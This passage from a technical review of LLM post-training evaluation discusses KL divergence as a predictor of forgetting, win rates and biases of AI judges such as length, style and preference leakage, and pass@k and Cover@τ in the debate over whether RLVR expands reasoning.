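If a small divergence means that a model has kept its abilities, it should predict forgetting under any training method. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence did so for SFT and GRPO. They used these methods to train dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

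In a cleaner test, a small image classifier was trained to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so many different policies could score perfectly. Forgetting, measured on pictures of clothing, followed the same curve against KL divergence for SFT and reinforcement learning, with an R² of 0.96. The researchers then worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so in this setting the advantage came from how close the trained model stayed to the original, not from the algorithm.

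Two other methods tested on the science task help separate the effect of training on the model's own outputs from the effect of learning from bad answers. A version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. SimPO, a DPO-type loss that uses rejected answers but trains on fixed data, behaved like SFT. Training on the model's own outputs therefore appears to matter more.

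Later results are less consistent. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on new documents, without reinforcement learning. On invented news, a larger divergence went with more forgetting in all four comparisons, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical text, three of the four correlations were negative, down to −0.55. Each correlation used only six models, so it would need a magnitude above about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and none of the eight reaches that. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the rule that forgetting increases with divergence.

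Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that a reinforcement learning model forgot less than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. They measured the divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld et al.'s rule concerns divergence on the new task. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

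How much a model forgets depends on the example answers as well as the training method. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used demonstrations from Qwen3-32B for SFT and found much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, whose own outputs were presumably closer to Qwen3-32B's. The Qwen SFT model even beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside its training domain.

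Theoretical work is consistent with this. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models old and new behaviour as two bell curves. SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero, but if a share λ of the training data is old, the old behaviour keeps exactly weight λ. Reinforcement learning (RL) preserves the old behaviour in this setup, but *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that RL's target already includes that behaviour and SFT's does not, so the comparison changes the training target as well as the method.

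Some researchers already use KL divergence as a proxy for forgetting. *GFT* (2026) did so for SFT, GRPO and a new method, but also tested the models on general benchmarks, where SFT again did worst. Such tests are still necessary because, with an R² of 0.71, two models with equal divergence can have forgotten different amounts.

### Comparisons that equal divergence makes fair

Comparing models at equal KL divergence is fair when they come from runs of one method with different settings, or from methods that optimize the same reward under the same KL penalty. The measurements must also use the same reference model, prompts, KL direction and estimator. If two developers each measure from their own SFT checkpoint, their curves cannot be compared on the same plot.

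The plot can show whether the finished SFT or RLHF model has higher quality for its distance from their common starting point. The difference cannot be attributed to the method, because SFT is not designed to limit the divergence and the SFT model's position depends on who wrote its training examples. Models with equal divergence may also differ in the amount of optimisation or forgetting, so each of these needs its own measurement.

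## Win rates and AI judges

Many plots of quality against KL divergence use win rate as the measure of quality, and papers on new training methods often report it first. A win rate is the share of prompts for which a judge prefers a model's answer to a comparison model's. The judge can be a person, but is now often another language model, which is faster and cheaper.

### How a win rate works

With w wins and d ties over N prompts, the usual formula counts a tie as half a win:

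win rate = (w + d/2) / N

AlpacaEval 2, a widely used benchmark, has 805 prompts, so a model with 400 wins, 45 ties and 360 losses would score 52.5%. In the standard setup, the same version of GPT-4 writes the comparison answers and acts as the judge. Arena-Hard, another benchmark, has 500 prompts. Its judge first writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the two models' answers on a five-point scale, according to *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024). It compares each pair in both orders to offset any bias towards the answer that comes first.

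A win rate is specific to the prompts, comparison model and judge used to measure it. Changing any of them can change the ranking of two models.

### The argument that only win rate will do

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask which scores preference data can justify without further assumptions. They set two requirements:

- **Preference consistency.** With one prompt, one answer from the model and one comparison answer, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer.
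- **Prevalence consistency.** Every prompt, answer and comparison answer must count in proportion to how often it occurs.

They prove that the only scores that meet both requirements have the form

E[ h( P(y preferred to y₀ | x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the model, y₀ is an answer sampled from the comparison model, and h is any increasing function. The ordinary win rate uses h(p) = p. Ranking accuracy fails the second requirement because it uses stored answers that the model may almost never generate.

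The choice of h can change which model ranks higher. Suppose Model 1 has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, while Model 2 has a 95% chance on half the prompts and 20% on the rest. Model 1 has the higher win rate, 60% to 57.5%. But with h(p) = log(p/(1−p)), Model 2 scores higher, 0.78 to 0.41. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this score is the average reward minus a constant, so RLHF would favour Model 2.

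The proof uses preferences as the only standard. An evaluator who also assumes that correct solutions to mathematics problems are better than wrong ones can reasonably use accuracy as a metric, even if a judge sometimes prefers a well-written wrong solution.

### Whether win rate favours preference training

RLHF maximises a form of win rate, less the KL penalty. DPO shares RLHF's ideal solution, but Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. SFT on the preferred answers from a set of pairs is more limited still. If both answers in each pair come from the starting model, perfect SFT has a win rate over that model of

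0.5 + 2 · Var( average chance that an answer beats the starting model's )

with the variance taken over the starting model's answers to a prompt and averaged over prompts. In the earlier example with three answers and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, those chances are 35% for A, 57% for B and 76% for C. The variance is 0.0255, which gives SFT a win rate of 55%.

| Policy | A | B | C | Win rate over the reference model |
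|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| SFT on preferred answers | 35% | 34% | 30% | 55% |
| RLHF or DPO optimum, β = 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 63% |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 76% |

In theory, win rate favours preference training. However, the formula covers only SFT on the model's own preferred answers. SFT on answers from a better writer could do much better.

The theoretical advantage may also fail to appear in practice. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B with all three methods, using one "oracle" model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. SFT did about as well as the formula predicted, but RLHF did much worse. On the OpenAssistant dataset, RLHF's win rates over the starting model were 62, 64, 67 and 58% at β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, although an ideal optimiser would do best at the smallest β. Replacing the learned reward with the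 oracle's judgments lowered the win rates to between 44 and 54%.

Across variants of RLHF, the training loss predicted win rate better than the choice of h or β did. A low win rate for RLHF can therefore mean that the optimisation failed, and Zhang and Ranganath recommend repeating runs with different random seeds.

### Longer answers

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's ordinary answers on AlpacaEval with answers it gave when prompted to be concise or detailed. With GPT-4 as the judge, the concise answers beat the ordinary ones 16% of the time, and the detailed answers beat them 66% of the time. Human judges showed a similar preference for detail, with win rates of 11% and 62%.

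Hu and colleagues divide the quality a judge sees into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability includes correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. They estimate it by the answer's conditional entropy.

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of desirability by asking GPT-4 for biased, illogical or toxic answers while keeping information mass roughly constant. Each kind of answer won far less than half the time. Repeating GPT-4's ordinary answer three times, which adds length but no information, also lowered its win rate, which they attribute to a loss of consistency. The concise and detailed prompts changed information mass instead, and win rate rose with it. These results suggest that the judge's choices depended more on information than on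 length itself. They don't test Hu and colleagues' assumption that the effects of desirability and information mass simply add together.

Preference training can exaggerate a feature such as length because the model learns from the difference between two answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed this with bold section headings. Before this training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two increased it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. If the preferred answers in a dataset are slightly longer than the rejected ones, DPO could lengthen a model's answers in the same way.

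Hu and colleagues measured how much of DPO's higher win rate depends on length. They compared the SFT and DPO versions of Tülu 2, first on ordinary AlpacaEval and then against answers of similar length. For the second test, GPT-4 wrote answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and they compared each model's answer with a GPT-4 answer from the same range.

| Model size | Average words, SFT → DPO | DPO's gain on AlpacaEval | DPO's gain with lengths matched |
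|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between two thirds and five sixths of the gain remained after matching for length. Each range is 200 words wide, so a model's answer could still be much longer than its competitor's, and length may also account for some of the remaining gain.

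### How length correction changes a ranking

AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which *SP^2DPO* (2026) credits to Dubois and colleagues. It estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the comparison model's. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) gives the regression as

P(win) = σ( α · tanh(Δℓ) + β · d + γ )

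Δℓ is the standardised difference in length, d is the difficulty of the prompt and γ is the advantage that remains. The tanh function makes each extra unit of length count for less than the one before. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the evaluator sets Δℓ to zero and averages the predicted probabilities.

Suppose a model wins 60% of the time on prompts with d = 0, its answers are one unit longer than the comparison model's, and α = 1. Its log-odds of winning are 0.41. Subtracting tanh(1), or 0.76, leaves −0.36, so the correction lowers the win rate from 60% to 41%, which is below the 50% needed to tie.

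That is the right result if the extra text is padding, but not if it contains information the user needs. Hu and colleagues compared raw and corrected scores with human verdicts for three sets of GPT-4 answers. The prompt for the third set asked for relevance and logic as well as detail.

| Prompt | People | GPT-4 judge, raw | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | People, lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
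| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues criticise the length-controlled score for differing from the human verdicts in the first column, but those verdicts include the effect of length that the score is meant to remove. Comparing the score with the last column is fairer, and the gaps there are smaller, at about 6, 2 and 10 points. The score still has a problem, because it ranked the second set of answers above the third, while people preferred the third even with lengths matched.

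Length correction may also change which training signal looks better. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of answers, one from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one version with the larger model's answer always labeled as preferred, and another with GPT-4o choosing between the same answers. The labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs. Over 11 benchmarks, the model trained on the size-based labels averaged 63.4, and the one trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9.

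Performance was similar except on AlpacaEval 2, where the model trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse. Its answers were about 200 characters longer, and Geng and colleagues think the length correction probably explains the lower score. They do not report the raw win rates that would confirm this explanation. The correction may even have affected which model had the higher average, since the model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher on seven of the other ten benchmarks, by a total of 4.3 points.

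Reporting more than one length correction makes such cases easier to spot. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) corrected for length with a regression and, separately, by keeping only prompts on which the two answers differed in length by at most 25%. All three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B on the raw win rate and under both corrections. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote the longer answers, which could have explained its raw win rate, but the same result under both corrections is good evidence that length did not cause the preference.

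### Style and substance

Judges also respond to style. Feuer and colleagues asked four AI judges to rate answers overall and on five qualities. Across models, style ratings had an average correlation of 0.999 with overall ratings, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This does not prove that style determined the overall ratings, since a judge with a good overall impression of an answer may have rated its style more generously.

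A second experiment gives better evidence of cause. Feuer and colleagues altered all of one model's answers and measured how far its Arena-Hard score fell. Inserting one important factual error into each answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. A single factual error changes less of the text than a sarcastic tone throughout, but most users would consider the error the more serious fault.

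"Style Outweighs Substance" introduces SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark) to measure substance separately from style. SOS-Bench combines 19 existing benchmarks and has 152,380 test items with known answers, covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The paper concludes that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with these three qualities.

Part of their evidence is a comparison of eight leading models on other benchmarks. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. The two lower correlations are consistent with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong one.

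The more direct evidence comes from comparing Llama-3-8B models before and after DPO. The model in each row was first trained on a different SFT dataset, and all three DPO runs used preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
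| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

With Magpie, DPO more than doubled the Arena-Hard score but lowered world knowledge and raised safety by five points. Changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Win rates alone would greatly overstate how much DPO improved what SOS-Bench measures, though they may still reflect real improvements that SOS-Bench doesn't measure, such as clearer explanations. Feuer and colleagues tried only one preference dataset, and its labels came from an AI system, which raises a separate problem when another AI system is the judge.

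### When the judge is related to the training data

If the same model labels the preference data in RLAIF and judges the win rate, the evaluation partly repeats the training objective, much like scoring an RLHF policy with its own reward model. The trained model may have improved, perhaps because the labeller assessed responses well, but win rates from this judge cannot distinguish improvement from a closer match to the judge's preferences.

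Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term "preference leakage" for the bias that results when a judge is related to the model that generated the training data. *Preference Leakage* distinguishes three such relationships: the two can be the same model, one can descend from the other through training, or both can belong to one family, such as GPT.

Their main experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers used each set to fine-tune a separate copy of a pretrained "student" model. They then compared the students two at a time, with the models that had written the training data as judges. If WR(i,j) is the win rate that judge j gives student i, the leakage for that student is

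( WR(i,i) − A ) / A, where A = ( WR(i,i) + WR(i,j) ) / 2

The leakage score averages this over the two students. If each judge prefers its own student 60% of the time and there are no ties, A is 50% and the score is 20%. A score of zero means each student gets the same win rate from both judges.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with the larger Qwen 2.5 14B as the student. Leakage was substantial only when one of the two judges was Gemini. The score detects only differences between judges, so two judges that both favour long answers could have a score of zero.

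Using the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison, Li and colleagues then varied how closely each judge was related to the model that generated the data:

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
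| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias also depended heavily on the training method. The bias score was 23.6% for SFT on AI-written answers and 5.2% for DPO on AI-labelled pairs, the case closest to RLAIF. The DPO model had first gone through SFT on human-written data, and the AI systems only chose between its own answers. A judge related to the training data can therefore be more biased towards an SFT model that imitates its writing than towards a DPO model trained on its choices. This result comes from one pair of judges and one student model.

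The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. In a separate test, the GPT-4o and Gemini bias score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, so much of the bias seems to come from style.

Familiarity appears to be part of the cause. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests whether the same candidate receives more support from a judge in its own family than from other judges. Holding the candidate fixed keeps a family that writes better answers from appearing to be favoured. Every family tested had a significant advantage with its own judge. On average, judges also gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the same-family advantage by 61%. SFT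 on a judge's writing presumably makes the student's answers more probable to that judge, which may be why it produced more leakage than DPO.

### Unrelated judges and human checks

One remedy is to not let a judge score models from its own developer. When *CoEval* (2026) did this, no ranking changed and no model's score moved by more than 0.016.

Removing a judge can change scores for reasons other than family bias. *DistressBench* (2026) tests crisis support using a majority vote of three AI judges. When one is removed, the remaining two must agree, so scores fall for every model. The researchers measured this fall on 14 models unrelated to any judge, then looked for an extra fall among the 11 related ones and found no sign of favouritism. Family bias therefore varies between evaluations, and an evaluator needs to test for it on the task in question. These exclusions are based on who developed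 the candidate, so they would not catch a model that another company had trained on the judge's answers.

Larger panels make verdicts more consistent, by up to 15% in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), but they do not remove preferences that all the judges share. Using different judges for training and evaluation helps only if the judges are independent. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains policies with one set of judges and evaluates them with a "gold-standard" judge. Because the training judges learned to agree with the gold-standard judge, this design can show whether a policy exploits the training judges' mistakes, but not whether the gold-standard judge itself prefers worse answers.

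Human ratings provide an outside check on AI judges. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used AI judges for both reward and evaluation, so its three authors rated 150 answers for harmfulness without knowing which model wrote them or how the judge had scored them. The judge's agreement with the human ratings was 0.786, close to the authors' agreement with each other, which was 0.807. But the judge rated some kinds of answer as less harmful than the authors did, so they rely on its scores to track changes during training, not to measure absolute levels of harmfulness.

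Human ratings can also help correct a biased judge. Li and colleagues collected human verdicts on pairs in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model than its competitor. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the prompt and paraphrasing the answers did not help.

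### Comparing four methods on five qualities

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, replaced a single win rate with separate measures of factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity. Proactivity means offering a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request. They compared PPO and DPO with two other methods:

- KTO, which learns from individual answers marked desirable or undesirable.
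- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and uses no reference model.

All four started from the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B and used a mixture of general and safety data. For most measures other than diversity, Llama-3.1-70B compared each answer with a reference answer and counted a tie as a success. This is more generous than an ordinary win rate, since a model that always tied would score 100% instead of 50%.

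DPO and KTO were the most factual on unfamiliar prompts. They also tended to write longer answers than the SFT model, whereas PPO's were more concise. DPO was the most proactive, and PPO had the best balance of proactivity and conciseness. Total diversity scores were similar. The largest differences were in how often models complied with harmful requests:

| Method | Test set similar to the training data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
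|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The SFT model had no safety data, so its row can't show that SFT is a less safe method. Comparing the other four models is more informative because they shared a starting point and a data source. In this experiment, PPO and DPO clearly resisted unfamiliar harmful requests better than ORPO did. Human annotators, who checked 1,920 answers across all the measures, agreed with the judge on 98.4% of the safety verdicts.

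The smaller differences need more caution. Janiak and colleagues used different learning rates for different methods and tuned PPO's KL penalty to avoid unnecessary refusals, so these settings may account for part of a method's lead. Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each answer was as good as the reference, and it had also drafted the reference answers for BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, although people reviewed and corrected them. It may have favoured methods whose answers resembled its own writing.

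## Pass@k and output diversity

A win rate usually depends on one answer per prompt. But in some uses a model can try several times, for example when a program runs each candidate solution against tests and keeps one that passes. Pass@k measures success in this setting as the share of problems a model solves at least once in k sampled attempts. Pass@k results are also the main evidence in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems.

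### How pass@k works

If a model solves problem i with probability p_i per attempt, then over N problems

pass@k = (1/N) Σ_i [ 1 − (1 − p_i)^k ]

Evaluators don't know p_i, so they sample n answers to each problem, with n at least k, and count the c correct ones. The standard estimate for one problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that include no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula would give 0.49. That shortcut is too low on average, while the standard estimate is unbiased.

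The value of k can determine which model scores higher. Suppose model A has a 0.3 chance of solving each problem per attempt, while model B has a 0.9 chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.50 |

Model B is better for a user who sees only one answer, but Model A is better with two or more attempts if there is a way to identify the correct answer.

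### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024 competition problems, with k up to 128 or 1,024. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, where most of the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

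The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find solutions more efficiently but adds no reasoning ability beyond the base model's. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger teacher stayed above its base model at every k tested.

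Their own controlled runs are less uniform than this conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and at k = 256 three of the six slightly beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test set, and all six did on MATH500. Coverage fell as training with GRPO went on:

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
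| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

### Guesses, objectives and token limits

With enough attempts, a model can solve problems by guessing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give the example of a probability task whose test set has only 30 different answers. Guessing at random among these would solve 97% of the problems within 100 attempts, and the base model in their experiment solved every problem within 8,192.

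Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that rare successes might be lucky guesses, so they read the reasoning behind them. The base model solved 25 GSM8K problems less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. For the trained model, the count was 23 of 25. The pass@k curves also crossed in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing probably doesn't explain their result, though it could on a benchmark with few possible answers.

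Another objection is that RLVR optimises for a single attempt. It maximises the average success rate, regardless of how successes are distributed across problems. If one problem's success rate rises from 30% to 80% and another's falls from 1% to zero, the average reward goes up. But the second problem had a 92% chance of at least one solution in 256 attempts, and now it has none. Pass@256 therefore measures something RLVR doesn't optimise. This mismatch doesn't fully explain a loss at large k, because a perfect optimiser wouldn't need to give up the second problem. The RLHF formula with a reward of 1 for correct answers raises the odds of success on every problem the base model can solve. The ideal model would therefore be ahead at every k, so a loss at large k suggests that training fell short of its optimum.

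Token limits can distort the comparison too, because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. An 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of the base model's answers and 12% of the trained model's, and the trained model stayed ahead up to k = 64. A 32,000-token limit cut off 6% of the base model's answers and 0.4% of the trained model's, and the base model took the lead at k = 15.

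Chen Yang also set a stricter standard for a crossing. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. The new test requires the trained model to be significantly ahead at one k and significantly behind at a larger one, after correcting for checking every k at once. Of nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one passed, by a narrow margin. Four of the nine came from Yue et al.'s study, and all four had visible crossings. Failing the test is weak evidence against a crossing, because detecting small losses takes thousands of problems.

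On 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models scored higher than their base models at k = 1 but lower at k = 128. DeepScaleR was 7.6 points ahead at k = 1 and 2.0 points behind at k = 128, while ProRL was 11.4 points ahead and 2.1 points behind. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no significant loss. The reversal therefore occurs in some models, but it is small compared with the gain at k = 1.

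### Cover@τ

Dragoi and colleagues propose a score with an explicit minimum reliability. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ per attempt:

G(τ) = (1/N) · (number of problems with p_i ≥ τ)

Model A in the earlier example covers every problem at τ = 0.2 and none at τ = 0.8, while model B covers half at both values.

Pass@k is a weighted average of these values:

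pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

For k = 1 the weights are equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight shifts towards τ = 0. At k = 256 the weighted average of τ is 1/257, or about 0.4%, so pass@256 mostly reflects how many problems a model can solve at all, however rarely.

The ranking of training methods can change with τ. The table gives results for versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an integration task that differed from their training tasks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and KL-Cov adds a penalty on the tokens that most reduce the variety of a model's output.

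| Method | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| GSPO | 56.1% | 57.7% | 48.0% |

GRPO leads on the first two scores, but KL-Cov and PPO are seven or eight points ahead of it at τ = 0.8. A developer who needs dependable answers would therefore choose differently from one who can check many attempts. A high τ also gives no credit for sound solutions that a model finds once in a hundred attempts, which can be valuable when a checker is available. Cover@τ requires the evaluator to choose a level of reliability and makes that choice explicit.

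### Why rare solutions disappear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) traced the loss to "boundary" problems, which the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. In this experiment, GRPO compares groups of eight answers to the same problem. If the success rate is 1%, 92% of groups contain no correct answer. Every answer in such a group gets the same reward, so the group provides no signal to learn from. Updates from easier problems keep changing the shared parameters, and the model can lose the rare solution before training has reinforced it.

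Zhou tested this explanation with a change to GRPO. For each problem, the frozen base model writes eight answers. If none is correct, training replaces the reward objective with a KL penalty that holds the model near the base model on that problem. Over three runs on Omni-MATH, the change raised average pass@1 from 25.1% to 29.0% and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%, above the base model's 69.1%.

The size of this gain needs independent confirmation. Zhou's base model and first GRPO run have exactly the same pass@1 and pass@256 as Yue et al.'s on both Omni-MATH and MATH500, although Zhou trained for 1,000 steps and Yue et al.'s figures come from step 150. Separate training runs would almost never match this closely. Zhou also counts 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems of all kinds, which is impossible unless the counts use different units.

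Chen Yang's results suggest that the base model's low success rate on a problem only partly explains why training loses it. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never. On the 33 problems that each 1.5-billion-parameter model lost entirely, over half of its answers were the same wrong answer. A problem may be most at risk when many of the base model's errors are already the same mistake.

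### The price of a pass@1 gain

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, published a theorem in October 2026 about when such losses are unavoidable. It treats a model as a mixture of strategies, where strategy j has weight w_j and solves problem x with probability q_xj:

p_x = Σ_j w_j q_xj

Training shifts weight towards the strategies with the best average success. Suppose strategy 1 always solves problems 1 and 2, strategy 2 always solves problem 3, and neither solves anything else. Moving the weights from 70:30 to 95:5 raises pass@1 from 57% to 65% but lowers pass@10 from 99% to 80%.

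Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in pass@1 must make at least one problem harder. The pass@k curves are certain to cross if, also, only strategies with below-average success rates can solve the hardest problems. When one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve pass@1 without making any problem harder.

How well the theorem applies to real models depends mainly on whether they share strategies in this way. The theorem uses the same weights for every problem, whereas a network could learn to recognise which strategy a problem needs. Liu also proves that with separate weights for each problem, idealised training causes no loss at any k. The paper trains no models, and the only published results it examines are Zhou's, in which the modified GRPO beat the base model at every k measured. Liu suggests that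 the loss appears beyond 256 attempts. The theorem therefore establishes a loss under the stated conditions, but it does not prove the title's broader claim about every pass@1 gain.

Other researchers argue that RLVR can extend a model's reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a higher pass@256 than the base model's after training with a curriculum built around such boundary problems. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that the two sides describe different phases of training, both real. In their account, early training reinforces successful choices that are already common, and once the probabilities of those choices level off, longer training can make rarer, better ones more likely. The evidence on longer training is mixed. Yue et al.'s GRPO runs lost coverage as they continued,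 and ProRL, whose developers argued that prolonged training expands reasoning, showed a crossing by Chen Yang's strict standard on the new competition problems.

### What pass@k can settle

Pass@k can show which of two models is more likely to solve a problem within k attempts, under stated token and sampling limits. With matched training runs, it can also show how a method changed coverage. Chen Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and with SFT, then tested the models on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, though only one of these crossings passed the strict test. At 4,096 attempts, the GRPO models solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the SFT model solved 24 more. The SFT model's advantage may come from the written reference solutions it was trained on, which the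 GRPO models did not learn from.

Pass@k cannot prove that a model is unable to solve a problem, because a model that fails 256 out of 256 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 1%. It also cannot show why a model's score rose. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) divided the pass@1 gains of 20 released models into three parts. On physics problems, at the token limits used in training, the models gained on average 1.7 points by finishing more of their answers, 2.6 by being right more often when they finished, and 0.3 by solving problems their base models had failed in all eight attempts. The last figure subtracts the reverse cases.

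Those results agree with Yue et al.'s finding that newly solved problems contribute little in these models. All 20 models have at most 32 billion parameters and were trained on competition mathematics. The results don't establish a limit for reinforcement learning with more computation, other tasks or better exploration.

### Measuring output diversity

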